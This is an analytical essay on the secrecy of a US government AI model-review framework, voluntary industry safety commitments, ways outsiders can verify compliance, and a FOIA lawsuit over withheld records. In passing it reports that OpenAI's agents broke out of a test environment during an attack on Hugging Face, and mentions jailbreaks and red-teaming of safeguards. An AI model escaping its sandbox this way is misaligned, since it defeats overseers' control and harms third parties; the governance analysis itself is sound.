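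No developer is known to have refused a request to limit a release and gone ahead anyway, so outsiders don't know what would happen to one that did. The closest case is Anthropic's in June, which the two sides describe differently. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports the administration's side from David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, according to the Brennan Center. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been less than cooperative when officials asked him to resolve the jailbreak, and that they then "reluctantly" imposed the export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official made a similar complaint, but a source close to Anthropic disputed parts of the story and said the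 company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The administration's own account helps its critics more than Anthropic's does. If the administration is right, officials made a request, judged the response inadequate and took the product off the market, so turning down a request had consequences. If Anthropic is right, it had let the US government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before launch and still got an order with almost no warning. That would alarm developers, because it would show that cooperating doesn't protect a company, but it wouldn't show that refusing is worse.

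### Other explanations for the companies' compliance

The licensing argument is weakest where it infers coercion from compliance. Companies often do what a government asks because they want to, and AI developers had their own reasons for caution. Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April, as The Information noted, before any order or directive. OpenAI wrote that tests cannot capture every way people might use GPT-5.6, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Both companies had also agreed to government testing before June, as had Google, Microsoft and xAI, though none of the five then faced export controls on a model.

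Developers may also benefit from the arrangement. Just Security argues that cooperative regulation lets the leading firms gain legitimacy from the state and keep out competitors, so they have more to gain from shaping officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law. Just Security is as critical of the framework as the Center for American Progress is, but its account undermines the centre's argument, because if OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from the scheme, their participation is poor evidence that they were afraid to refuse. Both motives could be present, and OpenAI's evident annoyance in June suggests that fear, or at least prudence, played some part.

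The timing also favours the administration. Both June cases came before the framework was complete, when companies were confused about who was in charge. KEYT noted that the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the ban on Anthropic's models from the Commerce Department. OpenAI said it was complying while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". So even if officials were improvising a licensing system in June, the framework could be seen as the fix. Only the September request came after the framework, and it was milder because it concerned who tests a model first, not whether the public gets it.

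That request also had a public purpose. The official who described it said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first, so there is a case for giving it first to the people who defend hospitals and banks. This is a reason for an early review, but it doesn't make the review more voluntary.

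Some corporate advisers were fairly relaxed about the June order when it appeared. The Washington lobbying firm BGR called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point", but also reported a general fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray read the order's disclaimer of licensing as a sign that the administration was committed to a voluntary approach. It warned, however, that voluntary schemes with many members tend to become expectations, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Both firms were writing before the action against Fable 5.

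Calling the scheme a licence may be too generous, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually look up the criteria and can often appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico relayed by PYMNTS. Anthropic raised a similar objection, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and clear. A developer in Anthropic's position may prefer an open licensing law to a voluntary scheme, because it would at least know how to comply.

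On the second condition, the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the critics'. A frontier developer can legally decline the review, and it might face no consequences. But it would be risking its most valuable product, because it has seen the government pull a rival's models from the market within hours, and there is no published rule for when this could happen again. Declining is therefore a poor alternative to agreeing, though perhaps an acceptable one for a company with good lawyers. Small companies may find it easier to decline, since few of them make models that would worry officials.

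### Agreeing to terms one has not read

Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise the framework's confidentiality and intellectual property terms carefully before opting in. Firms at the August briefing could try to do so from memory, but firms that were not invited can't do so at all. They do not know, for example, what their engineers would have to hand over, who would be liable if a government tester leaked the model, or whether they could withdraw halfway.

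A firm that doesn't know the framework's terms can stay out or ask officials for a briefing, but it can't give informed agreement. Semafor reported that firms might not opt in for this reason. That could hurt the government too, because if a fast-growing developer stays out, officials lose the chance to examine a model they may care about.

Critics say this favours large incumbents. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the September letter calling for publication and argued in it that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. The large firms can plan a model's launch around the review and tell customers they have been through it.

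How much an invitation helps a company depends on how useful the review is. If the review is mainly a burden, with a month's delay and outsiders handling the company's most valuable file, the uninvited firms are better off. Nolan reported that some people saw the omission of open-weight models this way, as a help to companies trying to catch up. Others told her that it could hurt the makers of open models, because customers might prefer closed models that seemed to be "government-approved". The makers were unsure whether they could submit a model and what would follow if they did. No one has yet shown that customers prefer closed models for this reason, but the prediction is reasonable for banks and public agencies, which tend to like official approval.

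The advantage is easier to see among the trusted partners, who get covered models before their competitors do. The order has no criteria for choosing partners, so the law firm A&O Shearman, cited in Just Security, urged companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively". Companies with a Washington office can do this more easily than others. Protect Democracy observes that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become partners, and that businesses can't tell whether their suppliers have privileged access.

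Secrecy also weakens the claim that the companies agreed to the framework, even if every one of them did so gladly. That claim is usually a reply to a complaint about unfairness, and it works only if others can see what the companies agreed to. The September request about the UK institute is an example. The order gives the government a covered model before "other trusted partners", so the framework may include a rule that foreign testers have to wait. If it does, ONCD was only reminding OpenAI and Anthropic of something they had accepted, but if it doesn't, ONCD was making a new demand of companies that had reason to be nervous about refusing. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the public still does not know whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments.

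The same uncertainty hurts the administration. The framework may contain a clause letting companies withdraw at any time without penalty, which would be a good reply to the charge of de facto licensing. But officials can't point to such a clause while they decline to publish the text, and a company that wanted to rely on it in public would have to quote a document it wasn't allowed to copy.

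## What can be checked with a published text and without one

On 29 September 2026, eight weeks after the closed briefing on the US framework, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed another voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. This time the White House posted the text online. The Accord has no penalties, and the framework doesn't seem to have any either, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what publication alone adds. It is only rough because the Accord covers how companies supervise their own models, while the framework covers government access to models.

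### What the six companies promised

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a single page, and much of its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
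2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

A company that did all this would have a working internal accountability relation. The board committee would be the forum, because it could question the engineers, compare their answers with the auditor's and have somebody dismissed. But the public might learn nothing, since none of the four layers includes a promise to publish the auditor's findings or even the auditor's name. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wanted the auditors to report to an independent federal agency. He told Reuters, in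 a story carried by The Standard, that they "can't just be auditors that report to" Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. Under the text they would report to a board committee, which is somewhat better than Khanna feared but is not a public body.

The Accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it to reporters as a start, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had apparently reversed direction since the June order. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw the Accord as an attempt to look responsive without regulating. Londono (2026) of the libertarian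 Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered.

These people disagreed about the Accord, but they could all read it, so Khanna could object to one layer and propose a replacement. Those who criticized the US framework in August had to rely on what unnamed attendees remembered.

### Which of the deadlines an outsider could check

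The September text had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines, which CNA (2026) reported in the White House's own words. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the deadlines as binding but added that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one. In the White House's wording, the companies "agreed to" some steps and "committed to" another, but only "will aim to" have a board committee meet.

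| Milestone | Deadline | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement appeared |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Little beyond the company's word |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the company reports a meeting |
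| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |

Only the first milestone is necessarily public, assuming that "announce" means telling the public. A company could still meet the deadline by announcing a process in two vague sentences.

Outsiders can check the auditor and the board committee if the company cooperates. Once a company names its auditor, anyone can look into what other work the auditor does for it and whether the auditor has ever tested an AI model. But the milestone only requires a company to hire an auditor, not to name one publicly. The commitment to a committee is even weaker, because a company whose directors never meet could say it had aimed for January and missed.

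The other two are nearly impossible to check. Most of these companies presumably already have staff working on model safety and could designate them as the internal team. A company that writes its own "minimum" standard can set it as low as it likes, and outsiders could not compare Meta's minimum with Google's.

But the dates are still useful, because on 1 January a reporter can ask six named companies who their auditors are. FedScoop did something similar after the 2024 election, when it was unclear what would become of the eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House. It asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to them, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A refusal to comment is weak evidence, and it counts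 as evidence only because the commitments the two companies had signed were public.

Publication adds much less when a text contains little to check. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe, published ten Dumfries House Principles on AI. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in September at a Scottish country house. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to LaCasse. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, and power must be subject to accountability. They also call for rigorous testing of capabilities that could do serious or irreversible harm.

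Most of the principles are too general for anyone to prove a breach. The one on human responsibility is perhaps the most concrete, since it covers decisions to kill, to convict, and to deny someone medical care or freedom. A developer that sold a court a system for convicting people without a judge would fairly clearly violate it. According to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), the document offers values and limits to guide decisions and is not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It was still unclear at publication whether the principles bind anybody.

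### How researchers scored the 2023 commitments

The Biden-era commitments are the best test so far of what outsiders can do with a published text. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights (the trained parameters) into three indicators: whether the company describes its cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

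The researchers then searched for documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, since it is hard to say, for example, what counts as "advancing privacy".

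The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, which is 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The weakest commitment was the one on model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

A company with a low score may have broken its promises or may just have said nothing about them. A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, and the companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments. If two companies had identical programmes for catching disloyal employees, one that described its programme in a blog post would get the point, while one that kept quiet, perhaps to avoid helping those employees, would get nothing. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about weight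 security could undermine that security, but they note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off, which also helps explain its score. Some commitments were a poor fit for some signatories. For example, companies that mostly don't develop models promised to protect model weights.

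High scores can mislead too. Scores for the commitment on watermarking and tracing AI-generated sound and images averaged 92.2%, but half the companies made no models of that kind and passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study was of public promises, but OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government because of their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, and outsiders couldn't read the terms of those memoranda.

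The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and that companies report what they have done, for example after six months. The Accord only partly follows this advice, because its milestones have dates but it requires no reporting beyond the one announcement.

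Still, people can use a method like this to turn a general suspicion into a specific question for a particular company, though nobody could have built its 30 indicators from a summary.

### A pledge withdrawn in public

A published text also lets outsiders notice when its terms change. The first version of the Biden commitments, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model. This widened the scope to include models from firms behind the frontier.

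The best-known change was in the opposite direction. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for models that could cause a catastrophe, which set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI advanced faster than its safety procedures.

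Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The company cited increased competition and a lack of regulation, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* relayed. A board member wrote that the company would no longer bind itself in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* explains that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The company also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to have outsiders review its risk reports.

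In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Readers could check this description by comparing the old and new policies. Anthropic keeps a public list of the policy's versions, and most of the recent ones come with a "redline", a copy in which every change is marked. Version 3.0 is listed without one, so readers had to find the changes themselves by comparing it with the previous version.

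The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI developer's safety commitments worthless. That conclusion is understandable, because a pledge that a company can cancel when it becomes burdensome gives little assurance. But openly withdrawing a promise is different from quietly failing to keep it. Anthropic gave reasons, named executives defended them, and critics could quote the promise's exact wording against the company. Publication didn't stop Anthropic from weakening the promise, but it did keep the change from going unnoticed.

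One of the new roadmap goals is a good example of a promise that outsiders can follow. In February Anthropic promised to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic said it would judge this in a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran between April and September. The goal had a date, a benchmark and a method of comparison, which is more than any of the Accord's milestones has. But Anthropic set the goal, did the comparison and declared success itself, so the evidence that the goal was met is the weak point.

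### What a court can do with a public promise

The Accord does not seem to give anyone a right to sue, but a public promise can have legal effects that its authors didn't write into it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes two main ways this can happen.

The first is deception. Suppose a developer tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, and a bank chooses its model partly for that reason. If the developer never hired an auditor, it made a false statement about something that mattered to the buyer, which is roughly what a claim for deceptive practices requires. A regulator or a private party might bring the claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a publicly traded company if the gap between its promise and its conduct amounts to a material misrepresentation, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. David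 Sacks relied on this kind of argument when he said that securities law and other authorities would penalise companies that ignore problems found by their auditors.

This route works best for precise statements of fact. A court could decide whether a company had hired an auditor, as it claimed, but would struggle to decide whether its controls were "robust". The route also works badly for pledges that a company made sincerely and later abandoned publicly. Anthropic's announcement in February probably weakened any claim that people who dealt with the company afterwards were misled about the pause. Somebody also has to bring the case. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

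Safety advocates raised a more basic objection to Sacks's argument, telling Reuters that these laws only address harm after it happens, while the threats they worry about need to be prevented. A fine for a misleading prospectus would not undo the damage from a major attack on a power grid. Relying on deception claims may also lead companies to make vaguer promises, since vagueness reduces the risk of such claims.

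The other route is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A court deciding what care is reasonable can look at what comparable companies do. Arnold & Porter warns that voluntary standards may over time come to be seen as the prevailing industry standard, which could affect companies that never signed. The Accord makes it easier to argue that its standards apply to them, because its signatories wrote that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should have the four layers. A victim of an AI-enabled attack could point to that sentence and ask why the developer had no external auditor. Customers could hold developers to the four layers sooner by writing them into contracts, and insurers could take them into account.

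However, industry practice is usually only evidence of reasonable care, not conclusive proof. It can also help the defendant, since a developer whose controls met a low industry minimum could argue that it had done what everyone else did. The Accord would show a court that a company should have controls, but it is too general to show which ones.

A victim can sometimes sue without showing that a developer broke a promise. OpenAI already faces a class action over the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. According to Duball, the case relies on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computer data, so this kind of claim would be available even if OpenAI had never made a voluntary commitment. Public promises are therefore most useful where no statute covers the conduct, which is still true of much of what developers do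 before releasing a model.

### What fails when the text is missing

If the White House had kept the Accord as private as the US framework, some of the five questions about accountability would still have answers. The ceremony would have shown who signed and that they had promised something to the president. The US framework has no published list of participants, so even who is taking part is uncertain.

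Without a published text, outsiders can't answer the question about the standard at all. Khanna couldn't have objected to the auditors' reporting line, and researchers couldn't have turned the text into indicators.

Evidence of what a developer did is much less useful without a standard to judge it against. Suppose someone learns that a developer gave the government a model nine days before the trusted partners got it. Officials might have asked for only nine days, or the developer might have agreed to the full 30. Without knowing which, an outsider can't tell whether to praise the developer or complain.

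Without a published text, a developer would also face few consequences for breaking the terms. A customer can't claim that a term misled them if they never saw it. If a developer publicly claimed to comply with the US framework, anyone who wanted to prove the claim false would need the text. A court might be able to order the text's disclosure to the parties, though the government would probably resist. A private term also can't easily become an industry standard, because companies outside the arrangement don't know what they would have to match. Customers might take their business elsewhere, but only if they knew that something had gone wrong.

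Officials have the text and can still impose consequences on the companies. An auditor or legislator who read it in confidence could check compliance on the public's behalf. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Proxies

A proxy is something outsiders can see that tends to go along with something they can't. The most detailed proxy for AI models is usually the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran. A system card may mention that a government body tested the model, and it includes results that outside experts can dispute. But the developer writes it and decides what to include. The 2025 scoring study gives some idea of the resulting bias. All 16 companies publicly reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Fewer reported what their models did badly, and even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not get the point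 for it.

A delayed release is harder for a company to fake, because the company loses sales. It is also hard to interpret, since the cause may be a government review, a failed safety test, a shortage of chips or a marketing plan. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company said it did this to make sure safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development. Without that explanation, outsiders would have seen only that no new model had appeared, and they might not have noticed that for months.

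The pause came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge. A company can evidently hold back a model without having promised to, though this pause concerned release and the old pledge also covered training. In November Anthropic's chief executive set out his case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which includes a list of voluntary steps the company had taken. It is a detailed public account, but Anthropic chose the subject and the timing. The pause may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. The company's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors reward announcements of caution, they are weaker evidence that a company is giving something up for safety.

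Company statements are more convincing when they go against the company's interest. OpenAI's complaint in June about government control over its launch is good evidence that the control was real, because OpenAI had little to gain from annoying the White House. A company's statement that it cooperated fully with a review is much weaker evidence. A company may also be unable to say more, because the June order provides for nondisclosure requirements in the framework.

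Other governments sometimes supply evidence too. Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή* reports that in September the UK AI Security Institute told British members of parliament that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 had not been made available for testing before release to it or to any other AI safety body outside the United States. This gave the legislators some evidence of how an American arrangement may work in practice, from an official body with no obvious reason to invent it. But they couldn't learn from it whether the US framework forbade sharing the model.

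Leaks can reveal what none of these sources would. In September The New York Times reported on internal OpenAI emails about security concerns that staff had raised months before the Hugging Face attack. Emails written at the time are better evidence than somebody's memory of a meeting, which most reports about the US framework depend on. But a leak requires an employee or official to take a personal risk, and it often comes after the damage is done. That person also chooses which documents to pass on. The absence of leaks proves very little about whether everyone behaved well, since people may have been afraid to come forward.

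Proxies are stronger evidence when combined. If a system card mentions government testing, the release comes a month later than planned, and two officials independently confirm a review, then a review almost certainly took place. Outsiders would still have to guess how demanding it was.

### An invented example: how much a pass is worth

Shortly before Trump signed the June order, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Engadget (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*) that it was "opaque" because it gave the public little view of the benchmarking process. He had not seen the final version. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the public's limited view of benchmarking can matter.

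Suppose there are 200 models, of which 100 are safe and 100 are unsafe. Someone who picks one at random should be 50% confident that it is safe. Now suppose the government publishes its test, and everyone knows that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. Then 90 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, so learning that the chosen model passed should raise that person's confidence from 50% to 82% (90 out of 110).

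Next, suppose the test is secret, and the reader thinks the government is equally likely to use the test just described or one that every model passes. The reader would then expect 95 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones to pass.

| What the reader believes about the test | Safe models that pass, out of 100 | Unsafe models that pass, out of 100 | Confidence in safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
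| It is the known test | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Everyone passes it | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Either is equally likely | 95 | 60 | 61% |

The same pass now gives only 61%. This is below 66%, the midpoint between 82% and 50%, because the pass is also evidence about the test. Passes are more common under a test that everyone passes, so a pass raises the chance that the test is worthless from 50% to about 65%.

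The public learns as much from a failure when the test is secret as when the government publishes it beforehand. Only the demanding test ever fails a model, so a reader who hears of a failure knows which test the government used. Under that test, 10 safe models and 80 unsafe ones fail, which leaves 11% confidence that a failed model is safe. In this example, secrecy therefore hurts the developers of safe models most, because the public gives them less credit for passing than they deserve.

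The example makes several assumptions that real reviews may not meet:

- Every model is either safe or unsafe, and the reader starts with even odds.
- There are only two possible tests, and the reader's 50% suspicion of the worthless one is a guess.
- Officials choose the test without regard to the model, and they report each result honestly.
- Publishing the test tells readers how often it goes wrong. In practice the text of a test doesn't contain its error rates, and somebody would have to measure them.
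- Publication doesn't change how models perform. If developers trained their models to pass a published test, a pass would be worth less than 82%.

The example also leaves out Jain's main worry, that an administration might use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. If readers suspected that, failures would lose some of their value too.

Under these assumptions, the government could restore most of the value of a pass without releasing the test. If it reported that one model had failed, readers would know that not every model passes, and their confidence in the models that passed would return to 82%. CAISI's running total of evaluations can't do this because it doesn't include the number of failures.

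## The reasons given for withholding the text, and who can overrule them

The White House has explained twice why it will not publish the US framework. On 3 August an official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". On 30 October, in a letter responding to a lawsuit, the government gave four legal grounds, including that disclosure could gravely damage national security. Withholding the text sounded like a preference in August but a necessity in October, which raises the question of whether anything about the text changed in between.

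The lawsuit also lets a judge question the government's reasons, read the text in private and order its release. The framework otherwise seems to lack such a forum.

### The lawsuit and the government's answer

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to see a federal agency's records unless the agency shows that one of nine exemptions applies. Within the White House, the act does not cover the president's closest staff or the National Security Council. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) evidently accepts that the act covers it, because in March it proposed its first rules for handling requests, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). If an office outside the act had held the only copy of the framework, requesters might have had nobody to sue.

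On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to ONCD, the Treasury, the White House science office and the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls. It asked for the framework's complete text and for records showing which companies were taking part or had been invited, and the legal authority behind the framework. It asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July through which officials and AI companies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

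ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office wanted the request delivered by another route. The other two had not acknowledged it within ten days, according to the memorandum that Protect Democracy filed with its suit on 1 September. The group asked for a preliminary injunction, which its lawyers conceded is uncommon in FOIA cases. They argued that each review of a new model is another use of rules that nobody can examine in time. Courts in Washington have accepted similar arguments. In 2006, for example, a judge set a deadline for records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping because Congress was holding hearings on it.

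In its proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for all "non-exempt" records by 30 September, together with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it withholds and states the exemption it relies on.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. These do not include the list of participating developers. Even if everything in the four categories is released, the public might still not know which developers have joined, except where a message about trusted partners shows which developer received it.

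On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Whether this broke the agreement depends on the agreement's wording. If the government had promised only to produce non-exempt records, as in the proposed order, it could comply by claiming that every record was exempt.

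Bot Mutiny described the letter and the index, which cover 30 records and 60 pages. The government withheld all the records in full and claimed it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privilege) |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 (privilege) |
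| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 4 (commercial confidence) |

None of the records is described as containing the GOLD EAGLE terms. The only record the government offered on legal authority is the draft order, written between the cancelled signing in May and the actual signing in June. It includes a discussion of authorities that ONCD had with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. So officials apparently found no separate document stating which law the framework rests on, and there may not be one.

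The government did not claim Exemption 4, which protects companies' trade secrets, for the seven-page framework itself. Trade secrets would have been the most natural reason for keeping an agreement about unreleased models private. But a passage stays secret if any one exemption covers it, so Protect Democracy still has to defeat all three exemptions claimed for the text.

Nobody seems to have reported a court ruling on any of these claims.

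### Whether the text is a national security secret

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. It therefore applies to the text only if someone with the authority to classify it did so and its disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security.

The evidence from August counts against the framework being classified. The official spoke to Axios about "things" in general and did not name the framework, but the remark was part of an explanation of why the White House would not describe it. Axios also noted that the June order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The next day, officials let staff from a range of companies read the text. Reading a classified text would have required a security clearance, and no report of the meeting mentions clearances. The ban on photographs is equally consistent with a classified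 document and an embarrassing one.

There are at least three ways to reconcile the August remark with the October letter:

- Officials classified the text later. The general rules on classification, which come from an executive order of 2009, allow this even after someone has made a FOIA request, but a senior official has to be personally involved or direct it, document by document.
- The text always had some classified paragraphs. The same rules require officials to mark each paragraph separately, so they should know which ones are unclassified, and those need some other exemption to stay secret.
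- The official was wrong, or was talking about something else.

In the letter, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the government claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording doesn't match any classification level in the 2009 order, which uses "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. This may only be loose drafting, but a judge should want to know the text's classification level, who classified it and when. The August meeting would be very hard to explain if the text had been Top Secret since July.

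Still, this is probably the government's best claim. Judges give a lot of weight to officials' sworn predictions about security and rarely overrule them. Because Protect Democracy believed the framework was unclassified, it stated in its complaint that it "does not seek classified information". If a court accepts the classification, the government can reply that the group never asked for the text.

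The security argument is more convincing for the messages about trusted partners. If attackers knew which organisations had early access to a model that excels at hacking, they would know where to try to steal that access. But the danger fades once the model is on general sale. The earliest messages date from late June and plausibly concerned GPT-5.6, which was released publicly on 9 July, according to Forlini. If so, by October an attacker could have gained access to the model by buying a subscription.

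### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to warn officials about threats by protecting the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" they share from public disclosure. For example, if a software firm reports a flaw it has not yet fixed, nobody can use FOIA to find the flaw and exploit it.

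This does not seem to protect the framework, because officials wrote the text and the act protects what others provide to the government. A rule about how long officials may keep a model also describes neither a threat nor a defence. The government's best reply is probably that the framework's security requirements count as defensive measures, since the statutory definition includes procedures that protect information systems. Some of those requirements may have come from the three developers that reportedly edited a draft. But this argument would cover only a few paragraphs of the seven-page text.

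The messages about trusted partners fit slightly better, because the government says it drew the names from customer lists that it received "for national security purposes", and those lists did come from outside. But nobody can learn how to attack or defend a computer from the name of a hospital that buys a model.

When Protect Democracy sued, the act was due to expire on 30 September, and the Senate had voted to extend it only to 11 December. A lapse would probably not have helped the group, because the act continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force.

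### Commercial confidence

The government cites Exemption 4 only for the messages to AI companies, where it has a reasonable case. The exemption protects confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies as confidential if the company keeps it private in practice, at least where the government promised to do the same. Customer lists are a standard example. If a rival developer learned which banks had early access to OpenAI's model, its salespeople could approach those banks.

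However, the decision to clear a customer came from the government, not from a company. The messages presumably also contain dates, conditions and perhaps reasons. Officials could black out the customers' names and release the rest. Readers would then learn how many customers officials cleared for each developer and, if the messages include application dates, how long each decision took. That might show whether officials treated one developer worse than another, one of the suspicions that led to the lawsuit.

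### Candour, privilege and working law

Exemption 5 protects communications within the government that a court would treat as privileged in ordinary litigation. The government invokes three privileges, which cover deliberation before a decision, advice from lawyers and the president's communications with close advisers. All three are meant to protect candour, because officials who expect their drafts to appear in the newspaper will write more cautiously or raise awkward points by telephone instead of in writing.

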